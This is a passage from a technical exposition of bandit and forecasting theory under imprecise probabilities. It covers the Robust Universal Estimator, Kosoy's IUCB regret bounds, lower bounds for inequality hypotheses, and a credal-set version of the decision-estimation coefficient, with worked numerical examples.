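With 1,000 hypotheses, δ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, these are about 12.2 and 470. The optimism bound allows an average overestimate of 0.047 per round, and this average shrinks like 1/√T. The inaccuracy bound does not depend on the number of rounds. If the hypothesis [0.4, 0.6] is true of a coin that the agent only watches, the forecast can be 0.7 or higher in at most about 2,200 rounds, even out of a million.

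Neither error includes forecasts for actions the agent never takes, so those forecasts may be badly wrong. The algorithm that turns forecasts into actions must therefore ensure that the agent explores enough.

### Why no bettor can profit forever

Both bounds come from the fact that no bettor can ever own more than the total wealth of 1.

The pessimist starts with about half the wealth, so its wealth can at most double, and the logarithms of its multipliers add up to at most ln 2. Since ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x² when x is between −½ and ½, it follows that

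ε × (total forecast reward − total reward received) ≤ ln 2 + Tε².

Dividing by ε gives a bound of 2√(T ln 2), or 167 for 10,000 rounds. Optimism compares the forecast with expected rewards rather than the rewards received, so the other 303, which comes from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, allows for chance differences between the two. The argument does not require any hypothesis to be true, so the optimism bound holds in every environment.

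The bettor for a true hypothesis starts with wealth 1/(2N), which can grow by a factor of at most 2N. The proof shows that inaccurate forecasts would make the bettor's wealth grow further. Let p be the distribution nature uses and q the member of the credal set nearest to the forecast F.

1. The bettor's multiplier is at least √(q(o)/F(o)), so 1/multiplier is at most √(F(o)/q(o)).
2. If outcomes came from q, the average of √(F(o)/q(o)) would be the sum of √(F(o)·q(o)), which is 1 − D²(F → C).
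3. Under p the average is no higher. If it were, moving q slightly towards p would bring it closer to F. The credal set is convex and contains p, so the moved point would still be in the set, but q is already the nearest member.
4. In each round, then, the expected value of 1/multiplier is at most 1 − D², which is at most exp(−D²). Markov's inequality, applied to the product over all rounds, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the bettor's wealth grows by a factor of at least δ·exp(inaccuracy).

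This factor cannot exceed 2N, so the inaccuracy is at most ln(2N/δ).

### Infinitely many hypotheses

The bound is useless when N is infinite, for instance when there is a hypothesis for every interval that might contain the chance of heads. In that case, Appel and Kosoy choose a finite number of representative hypotheses, called a cover, such that every hypothesis in the class is within Hellinger distance ε (different from the pessimist's ε) of a representative. This is the two-way version of the distance, so each set must be close to the other.

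The representative of a true hypothesis may itself be false. Appel and Kosoy therefore widen each representative to include every distribution within ε of its credal sets. The widened version contains the true hypothesis, so it is also true, and the market can run on the finite list of widened hypotheses. If the smallest cover has N(ε) members, the inaccuracy is at most

2 ln(2N(ε)/δ) + 8Tε²

for any choice of ε, and the optimism bound stays the same. The last term is the cost of widening, because a forecast inside the widened set may lie slightly outside the true one.

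If the hypotheses are all the intervals of a coin's chance of heads, at most 6,328 representatives are needed for ε = 0.005. The bound on inaccuracy is then about 30 for 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, and it rises to about 39 for a million rounds and ε = 0.0005. In general, if the class has a finite dimension, the bound grows like that dimension times the natural logarithm of the number of rounds.

A single distribution cannot be widened and stay a single distribution, because adding nearby distributions turns it into a set. Widening can also help when every hypothesis on the list is slightly wrong.

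### Comparison with Bayesian forecasting

Bayesian updating is itself a betting market that conserves total wealth. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and its wealth is its current probability. The forecast F is the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' distributions. When outcome o occurs, the wealth of a bettor with distribution q is multiplied by q(o)/F(o). Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, use the fact that such a forecaster's total logarithmic loss is at most ln N above that of the best of N hypotheses.

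If one hypothesis matches the actual distribution exactly, the argument in the previous proof bounds the Bayesian forecaster's inaccuracy by ½ ln N + ln(1/δ). For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this bound is 8.1, compared with 12.2 for the Robust Universal Estimator. Without a pessimist, the argument also limits optimism to about 400 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 470. Allowing partial hypotheses therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, though each forecast requires solving a minimization problem instead of taking an average.

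The market, like a Bayesian forecaster, can give different hypotheses different prior weights. If a true hypothesis starts with wealth w instead of 1/(2N), its inaccuracy is at most ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ). The list of hypotheses can then in principle be infinite, as long as the weights add up to at most 1.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, takes this to its limit by covering every hypothesis that gives computable lower and upper bounds for the probability that the next bit is 1. A hypothesis whose bounds need a program of K bits gets a weight of about 2^(−K). Let d be the distance from the forecast to the interval in a given round. Kusum proves that, for every true hypothesis of this kind,

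expected total of d² over all rounds ≤ ½(K + C)·ln 2,

where C is a constant that does not depend on the hypothesis. Each extra bit of program length raises the bound by about 0.35. The forecast also approaches the interval with probability one, even if nothing computable describes how nature chooses within it.

The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy that moves any forecast outside the interval to the interval's nearest end. Under any true hypothesis, this correction improves the logarithmic score by at least 2d² per round on average. But the corrected copy is one of the hypotheses the predictor mixes, so the copy's total advantage over the predictor is at most (K + C)·ln 2.

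A predictor that mixes hypotheses built from its own forecasts has a circular definition. Kusum resolves this with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the output of programs that may call the same oracle, and may answer at random in borderline cases. Some reflective oracles are limits of computable approximations, but there is no computable bound on how quickly the approximations converge. Kusum's result therefore describes an ideal forecaster, whereas the Robust Universal Estimator can run on a computer when there are finitely many hypotheses and outcomes.

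## Choosing among infinitely many actions under linear constraints

Kosoy's thesis studies agents with infinitely many actions, whose hypotheses are linear equations about the expected outcome. One example is a city that sets its traffic lights without knowing how residents will split their trips between the beach and the cinema.

A third road crosses both the road to the beach and the road to the cinema. The city chooses how long the residents' light stays green and red at each junction. A driver whose light is green for g seconds and red for r seconds meets a red light with probability r/(g + r) and then waits r/2 seconds on average, so the expected wait is r²/(2(g + r)). The city counts the trips on each road, and its reward is minus the total waiting time.

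Suppose the expected totals are 800 trips by residents and 50 trips on the third road. The table gives the expected waiting time in seconds for three settings and two extreme choices by the residents.

| Residents' green and red times | All drive to the beach | All drive to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 at both junctions | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 30 and 20 at both junctions | 4,100 | 4,100 |
| 30 and 20 at the beach junction, 20 and 20 at the other | 3,900 | 4,700 |

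The second setting has the best worst case of the three. With 400 trips on the third road instead of 50, the first setting would be better than the second, at 8,000 seconds compared with 10,400. The city therefore needs to learn the two totals, but not how residents split their trips. If everyone drove to the beach all summer, the third setting would have been better than the second, but this does not count as a loss under maximin regret.

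After a summer of beach trips, a stochastic bandit algorithm would favor the third setting, but its guarantee would no longer hold once the residents changed their habits.

Adversarial methods allow for such changes, but the city has too many settings for them. Even if it limits each of its four durations to whole seconds from 20 to 60, it has about 2.8 million settings. The usual regret bound of order √(KT) is then useless for the first 2.8 million days, or more than 7,000 years.

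### Four assumptions

Let D be the convex set of possible outcomes, and let θ stand for a hypothesis. Kosoy assumes the following:

- Only the mean matters. The credal set for action a contains every distribution on D whose mean lies in some set K(θ, a).
- The constraints are equations. K(θ, a) consists of all points m in D with F(a, θ, m) = 0, where F is a known function with one component for each equation.
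- The reward is convex in the outcome, and it is Lipschitz, so a small change in the outcome changes the reward by at most a proportional amount.
- The hypotheses belong to a space of finite dimension. Each θ is a vector, and F is linear in θ and affine in m.

Write D_Z for the number of coordinates of θ and D_W for the number of equations. In the traffic example, the equations are

θ₀·(beach trips + cinema trips) − θ₁ = 0

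θ₀·(trips on the third road) − θ₂ = 0,

where the trips are expected numbers. The unknown totals are θ₁/θ₀ and θ₂/θ₀, so D_Z = 3 and D_W = 2. The extra coordinate θ₀ is only a scale that makes the equations linear in θ.

The first assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because an equation about the mean outcome can also fix the variance of a number t if the agent records t as the pair (t, t²).

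The second assumption is more restrictive. If the agent sees only its reward, an equation either fixes the expected reward exactly or leaves it unconstrained. The hypothesis "this action's average reward is at least 0.7" is an inequality, so it does not qualify. Kosoy excludes inequalities because equations make the proof much easier, and because simple examples with inequalities often had poor regret bounds.

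If the reward is convex in the outcome, the average reward from repeating an action is at least the reward at the average outcome. The reward in the traffic example is linear in the number of trips, so it is convex.

None of the assumptions requires similar actions to give similar rewards. F must vary continuously with the action, but nature may choose very different points of K(θ, a) for two neighbouring actions.

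The traffic example is easy in one respect, because every setting reveals the same two totals. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor prescribes doses of several drugs to the same patient each month. The probability of symptom A is f(a) + θ·g(a), where f and g are known functions of the doses a, and θ depends on the patient. Four similar formulas give the probability of symptom C, one for each combination of symptoms A and B. Nothing constrains symptom B, which may depend on the patient's history in ways nobody understands. The doctor learns almost nothing about θ from doses for which g(a) is close to zero, and so may have to try other doses to find out how the patient responds.

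### How IUCB works

Kosoy's algorithm is called IUCB, for "imprecise upper confidence bound". It keeps a confidence set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out, and it works in cycles:

1. At the start, the confidence set contains every hypothesis.
2. The agent picks the hypothesis in the confidence set with the highest maximin value. It then finds the action with the best worst-case reward under this optimistic hypothesis.
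3. The agent repeats that action and keeps track of the average outcome. The vectors θ whose equations fit this average exactly form a linear subspace. The cycle ends after τ rounds, as soon as some hypothesis in the confidence set is at least 2(D_Z + 1)·η/√τ away from the subspace.
4. The agent discards every hypothesis more than η/√τ away from the subspace and returns to step 2.

η sets the margin for random error and must be large enough that the agent is very unlikely to discard a true hypothesis. Under the stopping rule, a cycle lasts until its data can narrow the confidence set by a factor of at least 2(D_Z + 1) in the direction measured.

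For example, suppose the city already knows the traffic on the third road, so D_Z = 2 and the factor is 6. The first cycle ends when the margin has shrunk to about a sixth of the distance between the observed average and the farthest total still in the confidence set. The next cycle starts from this smaller range, and because the margin shrinks like 1/√τ, that cycle takes roughly 9 to 36 times as long as the first.

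The agent can use such long cycles because it chooses optimistically. As long as the true hypothesis is in the confidence set, the optimistic hypothesis has a maximin value at least as high as the true one's. If the average outcome of a cycle satisfies the optimistic hypothesis's equations, the average reward is at least that hypothesis's maximin value, so the agent has no regret. Otherwise, the outcomes conflict with the hypothesis, and the regret per round is at most the distance from the average outcome to the set of means that the hypothesis allows.

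A cycle may also never end. If nature keeps choosing outcomes that fit every hypothesis left in the confidence set, the agent never finds out which of them is true. But these outcomes fit the optimistic hypothesis, so the agent earns at least that hypothesis's maximin value.

### Why few cycles can be informative

Each completed cycle cuts a slice out of the confidence set. Kosoy proves that a cut that narrows a D-dimensional convex set by a factor of D + 1 in some direction removes at least 1/e², or about 13.5%, of its volume. The proof reduces the problem to a cone cut parallel to its base.

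Volume alone does not limit the number of cuts, since a set can lose 13.5% of its volume again and again. Kosoy therefore fixes a small width λ. Once the confidence set is thinner than 2λ in some direction, the proof treats that direction as known and measures volume only in the remaining dimensions. This can happen at most D_Z times. Between two such steps, the volume cannot fall below a certain minimum, because a convex set with very little volume must be thin in some direction. Every cycle outside a limited number then has a regret of at most order λ per round. The limit is

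6.9·D_Z²·ln(D_Z·R/λ),

where R is a property of the hypothesis class. For the traffic example with R = 2, 10,000 days and λ = 0.01, at most about 400 cycles are informative in this sense.

In an informative cycle of τ rounds, the stopping rule keeps the regret to at most a constant times √τ, plus the loss from one final round. With M informative cycles, the sum of these square roots is largest when all the cycles have equal length, which gives √(MT). The total regret therefore grows like √T up to logarithmic factors.

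### The probabilistic tool

The proof must show that the agent rarely discards the true hypothesis. In the traffic-light example, the difference between the number of trips residents make each day and the expected total has mean zero given the past, however residents choose between beach and cinema. The running sum of these differences is therefore a martingale. The same holds for every equation of a true hypothesis, because nature can only choose means that satisfy those equations.

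Kosoy applies the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to each equation. After τ repetitions of an action, the probability that the average outcome is more than δ away from the true hypothesis's solutions is at most

2·D_W·exp(−c·τδ²/D_W^(5/3)),

where c is a positive constant. The power of D_W comes from a theorem about how closely a sum of absolute values can approximate an arbitrary norm. The agent decides when to start and end a cycle by looking at the data, so Kosoy adds up the failure probabilities over all T(T + 1)/2 intervals of consecutive rounds. Because the bound is exponential, this increases η only by a logarithmic factor.

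The proof does not use any sublinear limit theorems, and the thesis does not cite any. Peng's law of large numbers would not be enough, because the agent needs to know how likely an error is after a finite number of rounds. Seyoum's exponential inequalities for vectors could work here, but they also rest on martingale bounds, so using them would not make the argument fundamentally different.

Some work on bandits does use nonlinear expectations directly. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022), in *Gittins’ theorem under uncertainty*, study how to allocate effort among several independent options. They prove that the agent chooses optimally, in a somewhat relaxed sense, if it computes an index for each option and follows the indices. Kosoy instead bounds the regret of an agent that does not know which credal sets apply.

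### Two parameters with no classical counterpart

The regret bound depends on two numbers, S and R, that do not appear in the theory of stochastic linear bandits.

S measures the angle at which the constraints meet the edge of the outcome space. Any point that satisfies a hypothesis's equations but lies outside D has a distance from D and a distance from the solutions inside D. S is the smallest ratio of the first distance to the second over all such points, hypotheses and actions.

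If D is a disc of radius 1 and the solutions form a line at distance h from its centre, the ratio is at least √(1 − h²). S is 1 for a line through the centre, 0.14 for a line at distance 0.99, and zero for a tangent. Near a tangent, small errors in the equation have large effects. The line at distance 0.99 cuts the disc in a chord extending 0.14 to either side of its midpoint, while the tangent touches the disc at one point, so an error of 0.01 in the line's position can shift an action's worst outcome by 0.14.

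For hypotheses that fix the probabilities of n logically independent events, Kosoy proves that S is at least 1/n. S is 1 in the medical example, where the hypotheses fix conditional probabilities in a sequence, and also in the traffic light example.

R is a kind of condition number. With a single equation, each hypothesis θ and action a gives a maximum of |F(a, θ, m)| over m in D, and R compares the highest and lowest of these maxima. Rescaling θ or F can change R without changing what the hypotheses mean, so one should use the scaling that makes R smallest. R is at most 2 for stochastic linear bandits and the traffic lights example, and at most 12 for the medical example.

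Kosoy's thesis gives lower bounds showing that neither S nor R can be left out. An example with a large R makes the reason clear. Let outcomes be points (u, w) in a disc of radius 1, and let the reward be u. Actions and hypotheses are both angles, and the mean outcome must satisfy

cos(θ − a)·u + κ·sin(θ − a)·w = 0,

where κ is a large number. If a = θ, this forces the mean of u to be zero, so the maximin value is zero under every hypothesis. But if κ = 1,000 and the agent's angle is off by a single degree, the solutions lie almost along the line w = 0, and nature can push the expected reward close to −1.

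Nature can instead keep the mean near u = −½ and w = 0 and add noise. The outcomes then look almost the same under all hypotheses that are not very close to the agent's angle. The agent has to search on the order of κ angles and loses about half a unit per round until it finds a good one. In this example R equals κ, while S = 1, D_Z = 2 and D_W = 1. If κ is as large as T, the regret is proportional to T. Any bound that grows like a power of T with exponent below 1 must therefore include a factor that depends on R.

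### The regret bounds

For every true hypothesis, and whatever nature does within its credal sets, Kosoy proves that IUCB's expected regret is at most of order

R·S⁻¹·D_Z²·D_W^(5/6)·√T,

up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term of order D_Z² times the range of the reward. The number of actions does not appear. Only actions that are optimal under some hypothesis matter, so the dimension of the hypothesis space limits how many the agent has to consider. The 2025 journal version adds a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, at the cost of a factor √ln(1/δ) and an extra term proportional to the reward range.

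The bound's constants are so large that, in the traffic example, it beats the trivial bound only after more than 100 million days, even with favourable values for the constants Kosoy leaves unspecified. The theorem is useful for showing how regret grows, but it gives little information about how a city's lights would perform in practice.

Kosoy also gives a bound that grows only logarithmically with T when the best action beats the others by a positive gap. The argument is simplest when every wrong action loses at least g per round in expectation, whatever nature does. A wrong cycle of τ rounds then loses at least gτ, but the stopping rule limits its loss to about A√τ, where A is proportional to η. So τ is at most about (A/g)², and the cycle loses at most about A²/g. Since η² grows like ln T and the number of wrong cycles no longer depends on T, the total loss grows like (ln T)/g.

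This argument needs more than a gap between worst-case values. Nature could make a wrong action only slightly worse than the best one for as long as the agent keeps choosing it, leaving the agent little evidence of a mistake.

Without a gap, no algorithm can improve on √T in general. Kosoy and Pathak point out that robust linear bandits include stochastic linear bandits, in which the outcome is the reward and its mean is θ·a. Nature can draw the reward for each action from a fixed distribution. The learner then faces the stochastic problem, for which Dani and colleagues proved a lower bound of order √T in 2008.

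For stochastic linear bandits with D unknown coefficients, Kosoy's bound is of order D²√T, a factor of D above the best possible order, D√T. One factor of D_Z comes from the stopping rule and another from the square root of the number of informative cycles.

Appel and Kosoy reduce D_Z² to D_Z with a different algorithm, which chooses actions using forecasts from the Robust Universal Estimator. They show that a cover of the hypothesis class at distance ε needs at most

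(4(S⁻¹ + 1)·R·D_Z/ε² + 1)^D_Z

representatives. The logarithm of this number is proportional to D_Z, up to logarithmic factors, so the total inaccuracy of the forecasts is too. The resulting regret is of order

(S⁻¹ + 1)·R·D_Z·√(D_W·T),

again up to logarithmic factors. In the medical example, D_Z is 10 and D_W is 5, so the factor that depends on the dimensions falls from about 382 to 22. Whether D_W has to appear at all was an open question in Kosoy's journal paper.

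Appel and Kosoy's theorem requires finite sets of actions and outcomes, although the sizes of these sets do not affect the bound. Neither algorithm has a guarantee on computing time, but Kosoy and Pathak later found a polynomial-time learner for the case where the actions and the outcomes each form a ball.

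## Hypotheses that only bound the expected outcome

The most natural imprecise belief about an action is a lower bound, such as "this action yields at least 0.6 on average". A lower bound is an inequality, and the interval of means in Peng's law is two inequalities. Kosoy's IUCB algorithm requires equations, so its guarantee covers neither. This limitation hardly matters when there are only a few actions, because an older algorithm handles inequalities at the usual √T rate. But inequalities can make learning extremely slow if there are infinitely many actions.

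### A short list of actions

Suppose there are K actions with rewards between 0 and 1. Let H be a true hypothesis and x* the action with the highest worst-case expected reward under H. After any history, nature would have to draw the outcome of x* from H(x*), so x* would bring an expected reward of at least V(H) in the next round, whether or not the agent takes it. Over T rounds, x* would therefore have brought an expected total reward of at least T·V(H). If an algorithm's expected total reward is never more than B below that of any fixed action, its maximin regret is at most B.

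This argument does not depend on the shape of the credal sets, so any algorithm for adversarial bandits works. Kosoy and Pathak use the standard one, Exp3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire published in 2002.

Exp3 gives every action a starting weight of 1 and draws actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. If it draws action a, which had probability p(a), and the loss (1 minus the reward) is ℓ, it multiplies the weight of a by exp(−ηℓ/p(a)), where η is a small constant, and leaves the other weights unchanged. The ratio ℓ/p(a) is the estimated loss of a, and the estimate for every other action is 0. Dividing by p(a) compensates for how rarely the agent tries a, so each action's estimated loss equals, on average, the loss that the action would have brought.

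The total weight W connects the agent's losses with those of x*:

1. W starts at K. At the end it is at least the weight of x*, which is exp(−η × total charge against x*).
2. In each round, ln W changes by at most −ηℓ + η²ℓ²/(2p(a)).
3. Averaged over the draw of a, the term ℓ²/p(a) is the sum of the squared losses of all K actions, which is at most K.
4. Comparing the start with the end shows that the agent's expected total loss exceeds that of x* by at most (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

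With the best choice of η, this bound is √(2KT ln K), or about 2,150 for 10 actions and 100,000 rounds. For a slightly different version of the algorithm, the theorem of Auer and colleagues has 2.63 in place of √2, which gives about 3,990.

If one of the ten actions yields at least 0.6 on average, the agent can expect a total of at least 57,850, compared with the 60,000 that this action guarantees. The agent does not need to know which action that is or which hypotheses are under consideration. If another action happens to yield 0.8 in every round, Exp3 averages close to 0.8, which is more than maximin regret requires.

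No algorithm can do much better in general. Auer and colleagues also prove a lower bound of √(KT)/20 for bandits with K actions, which is 50 in this example. Proofs of such bounds typically use actions whose reward probabilities never change, and a floor also allows such actions. The factor √K is therefore unavoidable, and a bound with this factor is useless when there are infinitely many actions.

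### Searching a sphere of directions

Infinite sets of actions are manageable when each hypothesis is an equation and the parameters S and R are moderate. To see what changes when a hypothesis is an inequality, let the outcome y be a point in a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions. Each action x is a unit vector, and the reward is x·y, the component of y in the direction of x.

A hypothesis is also a direction θ. It requires the mean outcome m to satisfy

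θ·m ≥ −½.

The average push against θ is at most half a unit. The points that satisfy this inequality form a halfspace, so the permitted means are the part of the ball inside that halfspace.

The maximin value is −½. The agent guarantees it by choosing x = θ, and no other action has a better worst case, because nature may always respond with −½x.

Regret in this problem must grow at least like T^((D−3)/(D−1)). To force this growth, nature responds to action x with the outcome −(½ + δ)x, where δ is a small positive number. The agent then earns −½ − δ, which is δ less than the maximin value.

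Nature may give this answer whenever (½ + δ)(θ·x) is at most ½, which fails only when x lies in a small cap of directions around θ. If the agent chooses a direction in the cap, nature can answer −½x, which causes no regret. Until the agent reaches the cap, the answers don't depend on θ, so the agent gets no hint from them about where to look next and can only try one direction after another.

The cap covers at most a fraction ½(4δ)^((D−1)/2) of the sphere. If δ = ¼T^(−2/(D−1)), this fraction is at most 1/(2T), so even T well-spaced attempts search no more than half the sphere. If someone picks θ at random, the agent misses the cap in all T rounds with probability at least ½ and loses δ each time. For at least one θ, then, the expected regret is at least

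δT/2 = ⅛·T^((D−3)/(D−1)).

For several dimensions, the table gives the exponent and the number of rounds before this lower bound allows an average regret of 0.01 per round.

| Dimension D | Exponent of T | Rounds needed for 0.01 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 44 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 156 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 305,000 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 7 × 10⁵⁴ |

The exponent equals the usual one half at D = 5 and exceeds it from D = 6 onwards, so the result does not rule out regret of order √T in low dimensions. In high dimensions, the search takes far longer than any agent could run. The bound for IUCB also depends on the dimension, but only through a factor multiplying √T.

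### How nature hides the boundary

Nature could not hide θ in this way if the hypothesis were an equation, such as θ·m = −½. Suppose the agent took an action x and saw the average outcome −(½ + δ)x. Only directions at one angle to x would satisfy the equation, so the agent could discard nearly all the others. Under the inequality, the same observation rules out only the hypotheses in a small cap around x. With D = 11 and T = 100,000, the cap covers less than 1/200,000 of the sphere. By contrast, a completed cycle of IUCB removes at least 13.5% of the volume of the confidence set.

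The agent would have to see outcomes on the boundary of the true halfspace to learn where it is. Nature can keep the outcomes well inside the halfspace for almost every action, and has to put them on the boundary only when the agent has already nearly found θ.

Better forecasts would not help, because an agent that forecasts −(½ + δ)x for every action x is already exactly right about every action it takes outside the cap. It is wrong only about the few directions it has never tried, including the one it needs.

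Equations can lead to the same problem if they are close enough to inequalities. For example, suppose each outcome also includes a warning light that comes on with probability

ε·(θ·m + ½).

Because a probability cannot be negative, this equation implies θ·m ≥ −½. If ε is far below 1/T, the light almost certainly stays off for all T rounds, and the agent is no better off than with the inequality alone. In the limit ε → 0, the constraint becomes a halfspace.

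The regret bound for IUCB reflects this, because it is proportional to 1/S and the parameter S is of order ε here. No power of T with an exponent below 1 could replace the factor 1/S, because for any such exponent there is a dimension in which regret grows faster.

### When the agent sees only its reward

The agent sees the whole outcome in the search over the sphere, but only the reward in many bandit problems. Kosoy excluded inequalities because simple examples with a bound on the expected reward had poor regret bounds, but does not give the argument in detail.

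A small change to the stochastic linear bandit shows how the difficulty can arise. In that problem, actions and hypotheses can again be directions in D dimensions, and the expected reward of action x is exactly θ·x. The best achievable regret is of order D√T, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose instead that the expected reward is only known to be at least θ·x. The maximin value is still 1, because the action x = θ must have expected reward 1. But the reward may be 1 − δ for every action with θ·x ≤ 1 − δ, and 1 for the few that remain. The agent then sees the same reward until it tries an action very close to θ. The counting argument gives a regret of at least ¼·T^((D−3)/(D−1)) for some θ.

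With 101 dimensions and a billion rounds, the argument holds for δ = 0.33. With probability at least one half over a random θ, the agent receives a reward of 0.67 in every round, although one action would have given 1 each time. Under the equation, the regret per round would be of order 0.003, ignoring constants and logarithms.

An agent whose hypothesis only sets a floor of θ·x on the expected reward has a weaker belief and should expect to learn less. Maximin regret already allows for this by comparing the agent only with what the floor guarantees. The agent still falls short of that guarantee, because nature can give bad actions high rewards. In the stochastic problem, an action far from θ yields a noticeably lower reward, and the agent can use the size of the difference to tell which direction to move in.

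### Remedies and what they cost

Extra feedback can turn an inequality about the reward into an equation about another quantity. In the traffic example, suppose the light at the beach junction is green for 30 seconds and red for 20, and the light at the other junction is green for 20 and red for 20. Residents then wait an average of 4 seconds on a trip to the beach and 5 on a trip to the cinema. Suppose also that the city knows the traffic on the third road but records only total waiting time. If residents wait 3,200 seconds in all on average, they may be making 800 trips to the beach, 640 to the cinema, or some mixture, so the reward shows only that the total number of trips is between 640 and 800. Once the city counts the trips on each road, an equation fixes their expected sum, however residents divide them.

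This is why Kosoy works with outcomes rather than rewards alone. Kosoy and Pathak compare this setup with partial monitoring, a branch of bandit theory in which the learner sees a signal that may not reveal its reward. In a robust bandit, the agent can always calculate its reward from the outcome, and the rest of the outcome helps it identify the hypothesis. Partial monitoring also uses a stricter benchmark, such as the best fixed action in hindsight.

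The search over the sphere shows that more feedback is not enough. Someone must also know a quantity whose expected value the hypothesis fixes, and the agent must be able to measure that quantity. The warning light meets both conditions in principle but comes on too rarely to be useful.

An agent that sees only its reward can still use equations about the reward's moments if it records powers of the reward as extra coordinates, as Kosoy suggests. For example, if the reward t lies between −1 and 1, a hypothesis may fix the expected value of (1 − t)² at 0.16. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the expected shortfall from 1 is at most 0.4, and the mean reward is at least 0.6. The mean can be as high as 0.92, if the reward is −1 with probability 0.04 and 1 otherwise. The hypothesis therefore only bounds the mean reward, but it fixes the mean of (1 − t)²,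 which the agent can estimate from its rewards.

The moment equation is a stronger claim than the lower bound it replaces. An action that always gives a reward of 0.8 satisfies "at least 0.6 on average", but its squared shortfall is 0.04, so the equation is false. The method also works less well for nearly perfect actions. If the expected squared shortfall is zero, the mean reward must be 1, but an expected squared shortfall of 0.01 lowers the worst-case mean to 0.9. Small errors in the estimate therefore have large effects for these actions, and S is small.

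The agent can also run Exp3 on a finite set of actions. On the sphere, this set might be a grid with a point within a small angle φ (in radians) of every direction. The grid point nearest to θ has a worst-case reward at most 0.87φ below −½. Nature may still reward neighbouring directions quite differently, but the argument only requires their worst-case rewards to be close.

A finer grid reduces this loss but requires φ^(−(D−1)) directions, up to a constant factor, and Exp3's regret grows as the square root of that number. The two effects balance when φ is about T^(−1/(D+1)), which gives regret of order T^(D/(D+1)), up to logarithmic factors. Halfspaces are therefore learnable in every fixed dimension. For D = 11, the exponent is 0.92, compared with 0.8 in the lower bound. Both exponents approach 1 as D grows.

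If the agent instead uses a short fixed list of actions, its regret keeps the √T rate but is measured only against the best action on the list. Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order √T without this restriction for halfspace constraints in decision processes with finitely many states and actions, even though the agent has infinitely many policies to choose from.

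## A general test of learnability, and learning over episodes

Each regret bound so far covers one type of problem, such as short lists of actions or linear equations. Any class of hypotheses has a decision-estimation coefficient, a number that largely determines whether an agent can learn with that class. Appel and Kosoy extend this coefficient from single distributions to credal sets, then use it for agents that act over many steps.

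### The price of information

In the original theory, each hypothesis gives one probability distribution over outcomes for each action. Suppose an agent has a forecast F of each action's outcome and draws its action with probabilities p. Some hypotheses predict nearly the same outcomes as F for the actions the agent is likely to take, so the agent will learn little about whether they are true. If one of them is true and predicts a much higher reward from an action the agent rarely takes, the agent may keep missing the extra reward for a long time. The coefficient is the loss that remains when p is chosen to minimise it.

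Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, define it as

min over p of max over H of [V(H) − average reward under H],

where the maximum covers only hypotheses whose average squared Hellinger distance from F is at most ε². Both averages are over actions drawn from p. An earlier version, in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, has no such limit and instead subtracts γ times the squared distance from the regret. The number γ is then the regret that the agent will accept for one unit of information.

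For an ordinary bandit with K actions, the earlier version is of order K/γ. Adding the term γε² for the permitted distance and choosing γ to minimize the sum gives a coefficient of order ε√K. With T observations, the agent can detect differences down to about ε = 1/√T. Multiplying the coefficient at this ε by T gives √(KT), which is the correct rate for bandits.

Foster and colleagues prove that this recipe works in general. Up to logarithmic factors, every algorithm has regret of at least T times the coefficient at ε ≈ 1/√T for some hypothesis in the class. One algorithm achieves regret of T times the coefficient at ε ≈ √(ln N/T), where N is the number of hypotheses. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that the same coefficient bounds regret from below and determines how much the algorithm explores.

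The remaining gap comes from estimation and can be significant. For linear bandits with D unknown parameters, the coefficient gives a lower bound of order √(DT), but the best achievable regret is of order D√T.

### Three changes for credal sets

The earlier urn example shows why Appel and Kosoy had to change the definition. Rewards are measured in units of 100 dollars, and the agent can bet on red or take a sure 0.45. H₁ allows probabilities of red from 0.4 to 0.6 and H₂ from 0.5 to 0.7, so their maximin values are 0.45 and 0.5. Suppose the current forecast for red is 0.42.

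The first change is to use the one-way distance from the forecast to the hypothesis, which is zero for H₁. If the true probability of red were 0.42 every time, the agent would never get evidence against H₁, yet a two-way distance would imply that H₁ is easy to tell apart from the forecast.

The second change is to compare V(H) with the reward the agent forecasts. The original formula uses the reward under H, which for a credal set would have to be the worst case. Many useful hypotheses constrain the reward of only one action, so the worst case for every other action is zero. An agent that took one of the other actions and earned 0.8 would appear to have lost V(H), although it might have lost nothing. Using the forecast avoids this, but the forecast must not be too optimistic, and the Robust Universal Estimator's pessimistic bettor ensures that it isn't.

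The third change replaces the sharp limit ε² with a gradual one. Over 10,000 rounds, with two hypotheses and a failure probability of 0.01, the estimator's bound on total inaccuracy is 6.0, so the allowance per round is ε² = 0.0006. The squared distance from the forecast to H₂ is 0.0032 when the agent bets and zero when it takes the sure amount, because that reveals nothing about the urn. A sharp limit would drop H₂ from the maximum if the agent bet with probability above 0.19. The agent would then bet about 19% of the time, and the coefficient would be only 0.006.

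But at that rate, the inaccuracy reaches 6.0 only near the end of the 10,000 rounds. If red comes up half the time, the agent could earn about 0.04 less per round than V(H₂) for almost all of the rounds, and the coefficient would not reflect this loss.

Appel and Kosoy therefore let a hypothesis at twice the permitted distance count with half its weight, one at three times the distance with a third, and so on. Their "fuzzy" coefficient for a forecast F is

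min over p of max over μ of { sum over H of μ(H)·[V(H) − forecast reward] },

subject to: sum over H of μ(H)·D²(F → H) ≤ ε².

Here μ gives each hypothesis a nonnegative weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. The forecast reward and the squared distance are again averages over actions drawn from p. The agent chooses p to minimize the largest weighted shortfall over all μ for which the weighted squared distance from the forecast is at most ε². The coefficient of the whole class, dec(ε), is the largest value of this minimum over all forecasts.

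In the urn example, the best choice is now to bet with probability 0.56, three times as often as under the sharp limit. The worst weighting puts a third of the weight on H₂ and the rest on H₁, and the coefficient for this forecast is 0.033. If H₂ is true and the agent keeps betting at this rate, then with probability at least 0.99 the forecast stays at 0.42 for at most about 3,300 rounds.

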